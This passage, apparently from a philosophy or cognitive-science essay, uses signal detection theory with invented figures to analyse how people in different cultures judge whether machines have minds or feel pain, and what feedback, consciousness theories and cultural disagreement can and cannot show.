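The function *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations, so *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.80) is about 0.84. A *d′* of 0 means the judge cannot tell things with minds from things without them. A negative *c* means the judge says yes on relatively little evidence, and a positive *c* means the judge needs more. The formulas assume that the strength of the evidence is normally distributed, with the same spread for both kinds of thing.

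Suppose that people in two societies judge items whose answers the researchers know. The figures are invented.

| | Society A | Society B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80% | 60% |
| False alarms | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | About 1.09 | About 1.09 |
| Threshold (*c*) | About −0.30 | About +0.30 |

*d′* is 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09 for society A and 0.25 − (−0.84) = 1.09 for society B, so the two societies are equally good at telling the two kinds of thing apart. Yet if one person from each society judged every item independently, they would disagree about 44 per cent of the time.

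Which threshold works better depends on how many of the items have minds and how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose 10 of 100 items have minds. Society A would miss 2 of them and raise 36 false alarms, while society B would miss 4 and raise 18. Society A thus avoids 2 misses by accepting 18 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. The Scottish girl who gave smart speakers the benefit of the doubt was making this kind of choice. Someone could agree with her about how likely the speakers were to have feelings but disagree about how bad each mistake would be.

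Agreement between societies also doesn't show that either can tell which things have minds. If two societies each attribute minds to 90 per cent of the things that have them and 90 per cent of the things that don't, they will agree about most items, but both will have a *d′* of 0.

A survey about machines measures only the percentage of people who say yes. It cannot measure hits and false alarms, because there is no agreed list of machines with feelings. If half the items in the example had minds, people in society A would say yes 60 per cent of the time. People in a third society who said yes to 60 per cent of things with minds and 60 per cent of things without would get the same result. The survey could not distinguish society A, which has some ability to detect minds, from the third society, which has none.

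Researchers can measure sensitivity when they know the correct answer. In the experiment with moving dots, they knew what each person steering the dots had intended, and German and Shuar adults were equally good at choosing the right label. The experiment could not measure a threshold for detecting minds, because a person had steered every dot. In a follow-up, researchers could mix in dots steered by a simple program and ask participants which dots a person had steered. This could show whether the societies differ in threshold, sensitivity or both, but not whether people in either society can tell which machines suffer.

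### Feedback and its limits

A child who reads "horse" as "house" soon reaches a sentence that makes no sense, or a teacher corrects her. People also correct others who misjudge what they are thinking or feeling. When a boy asks why his father is angry, the father may say he is only tired. The father can be wrong about himself, or lie, but over many such exchanges the boy learns which cues to rely on.

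People can learn what a machine can do by using it. A child who expects each smart speaker to have its own memory can tell one speaker her favourite song, then ask another to "play my favourite song". If the second speaker gets it right, she has learned that the two share information. An adult can find out whether a robot recognises faces, plans a route or notices that someone has left the room. Such discoveries can make people's judgments about a machine's agency more accurate, at least if "planning" means something they can observe the machine doing.

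Whether a machine can feel pain is different, because nothing it does would settle the question for everyone. It may say it is hurt, but its makers may have programmed or trained it to say so, just as they could have made it deny having feelings. Parents and teachers can tell a child she is right or wrong, but they are only passing on their own opinion. Such feedback can permanently change her threshold for saying a machine feels pain without improving her ability to tell whether it does.

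Lessons can make children seem more accurate just by making them less willing to attribute minds. Suppose a teacher gives pupils from society A lessons about machines until they answer like people from society B, then tests them on twenty machines that she considers mindless. Their false-alarm rate (how often they attribute minds to mindless things) has fallen from 40 to 20 per cent, so their average score rises from 60 to 80 per cent and the lessons seem to have worked. But their hit rate (how often they recognise minds that are there) has also fallen, from 80 to 60 per cent, and the test could not detect this because it included nothing with a mind. If half the items had minds, the pupils would score 70 per cent both before and after the lessons.

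Heyes thinks learned mechanisms work well because societies kept the versions that did their jobs. For mindreading, those jobs included understanding relatives, teaching children and cooperating with neighbours. A learned mechanism therefore has something like a proper domain, which is the set of cases in which its mistakes had consequences. People's success at reading one another's minds, whether it comes from genes or teaching, is weak evidence of how well they will judge a device that lacks most of what people share.

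Some of that success also comes from people adapting to each other's expectations. Heyes and Frith note that reading minds, like reading print, regulates how people behave, and Heyes adds in her précis that changes in how people understand the mind can change how minds work. A child who is told "You must be proud of your drawing" may come to feel and show pride as others expect. Engineers can also change a robot's behaviour to fit people's ideas of pride, but that would not show that the robot feels proud.

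### Whether a theory of consciousness could provide the correction

Scientists often correct judgments about things they cannot observe directly. A doctor who judges fevers by touch can learn from a thermometer that cold hands make her patients seem hotter than they are. If scientists had a good theory of which processes produce feelings, they could look for those processes in a machine, and people could use the results to correct their impressions. The lack of direct feedback would then matter much less.

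Researchers have not yet agreed on a theory of this kind, and machines would be the hardest case to apply one to. Researchers have to develop theories mainly by studying people, who can report what they experience. Suppose they find that a certain pattern of brain activity always accompanies feeling in people. They would still have to decide whether feeling depends on the pattern itself, which a computer might reproduce, or on the living tissue that produces it. Studies of people alone cannot easily settle this, because in people the two always occur together. If researchers chose the answer that seemed right, they would be relying on the intuitions they had hoped to correct.

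Even so, people may be able to correct some mistakes before a complete theory exists. Suppose someone watches two robots run the same program on the same hardware, one with a plastic face and one without, and says that only the first can feel pain. If a plastic face makes no difference to whether something feels pain, one of her answers must be wrong, even if researchers don't know which. Researchers could show people many such pairs and teach them to ignore features they agree, on reflection, are irrelevant.

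Training people to ignore irrelevant cues could improve sensitivity, because those cues would mislead them less. But it would work only for cues that people can agree are irrelevant. Most people would probably accept that eyelashes are irrelevant. They would not all agree about conversation, which might be a sign of thought or only something a machine can do without thinking. Training people to ignore conversation would mean assuming the second view. Consistency also doesn't show that people can tell which machines feel pain, since someone could consistently say that all of them do, or that none does.

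### What follows when cultures disagree

If people in one society say that a robot feels pain, people in another say that the same robot does not, and both mean the same thing by "pain", one group is wrong. The disagreement does not show which one, but both groups have some reason to be less confident unless one has better evidence or a better method.

Most disagreements in the surveys are less direct. When Castelo and Sarvary asked to what extent robots have minds, American and Japanese participants were both doubtful, and the small difference between them might reflect slightly different opinions or different habits in using the scale. If ratings express confidence, two groups can also reasonably give different ratings because they have seen different evidence.

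In other disagreements, people are using different concepts. A priest who says a robot dog has a spirit is not necessarily contradicting a psychologist who says it cannot feel pain. Similarly, a Japanese participant who says a robot has no *kokoro*, meaning it has no emotions, may agree with an American who says it has a mind, meaning it can remember and plan. To tell whether two people really disagree, researchers would have to ask both about the same specific ability, and what each would expect to be different if the robot had it.

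Someone might still worry that she would have answered differently if she had grown up elsewhere. That is a reason for doubt if the difference in upbringing has nothing to do with the truth, but sometimes it does. A person who grew up without schools or doctors might not believe in germs, but this gives a microbiologist no reason to abandon the belief, because her education gave her good evidence for it. Similarly, American students who have used computers for years have better evidence about a computer's memory than Ngöbe adults who have rarely used one, and the Ngöbe adults probably know more about the behaviour of the animals around them. But neither upbringing let people find out whether a machine was in pain.
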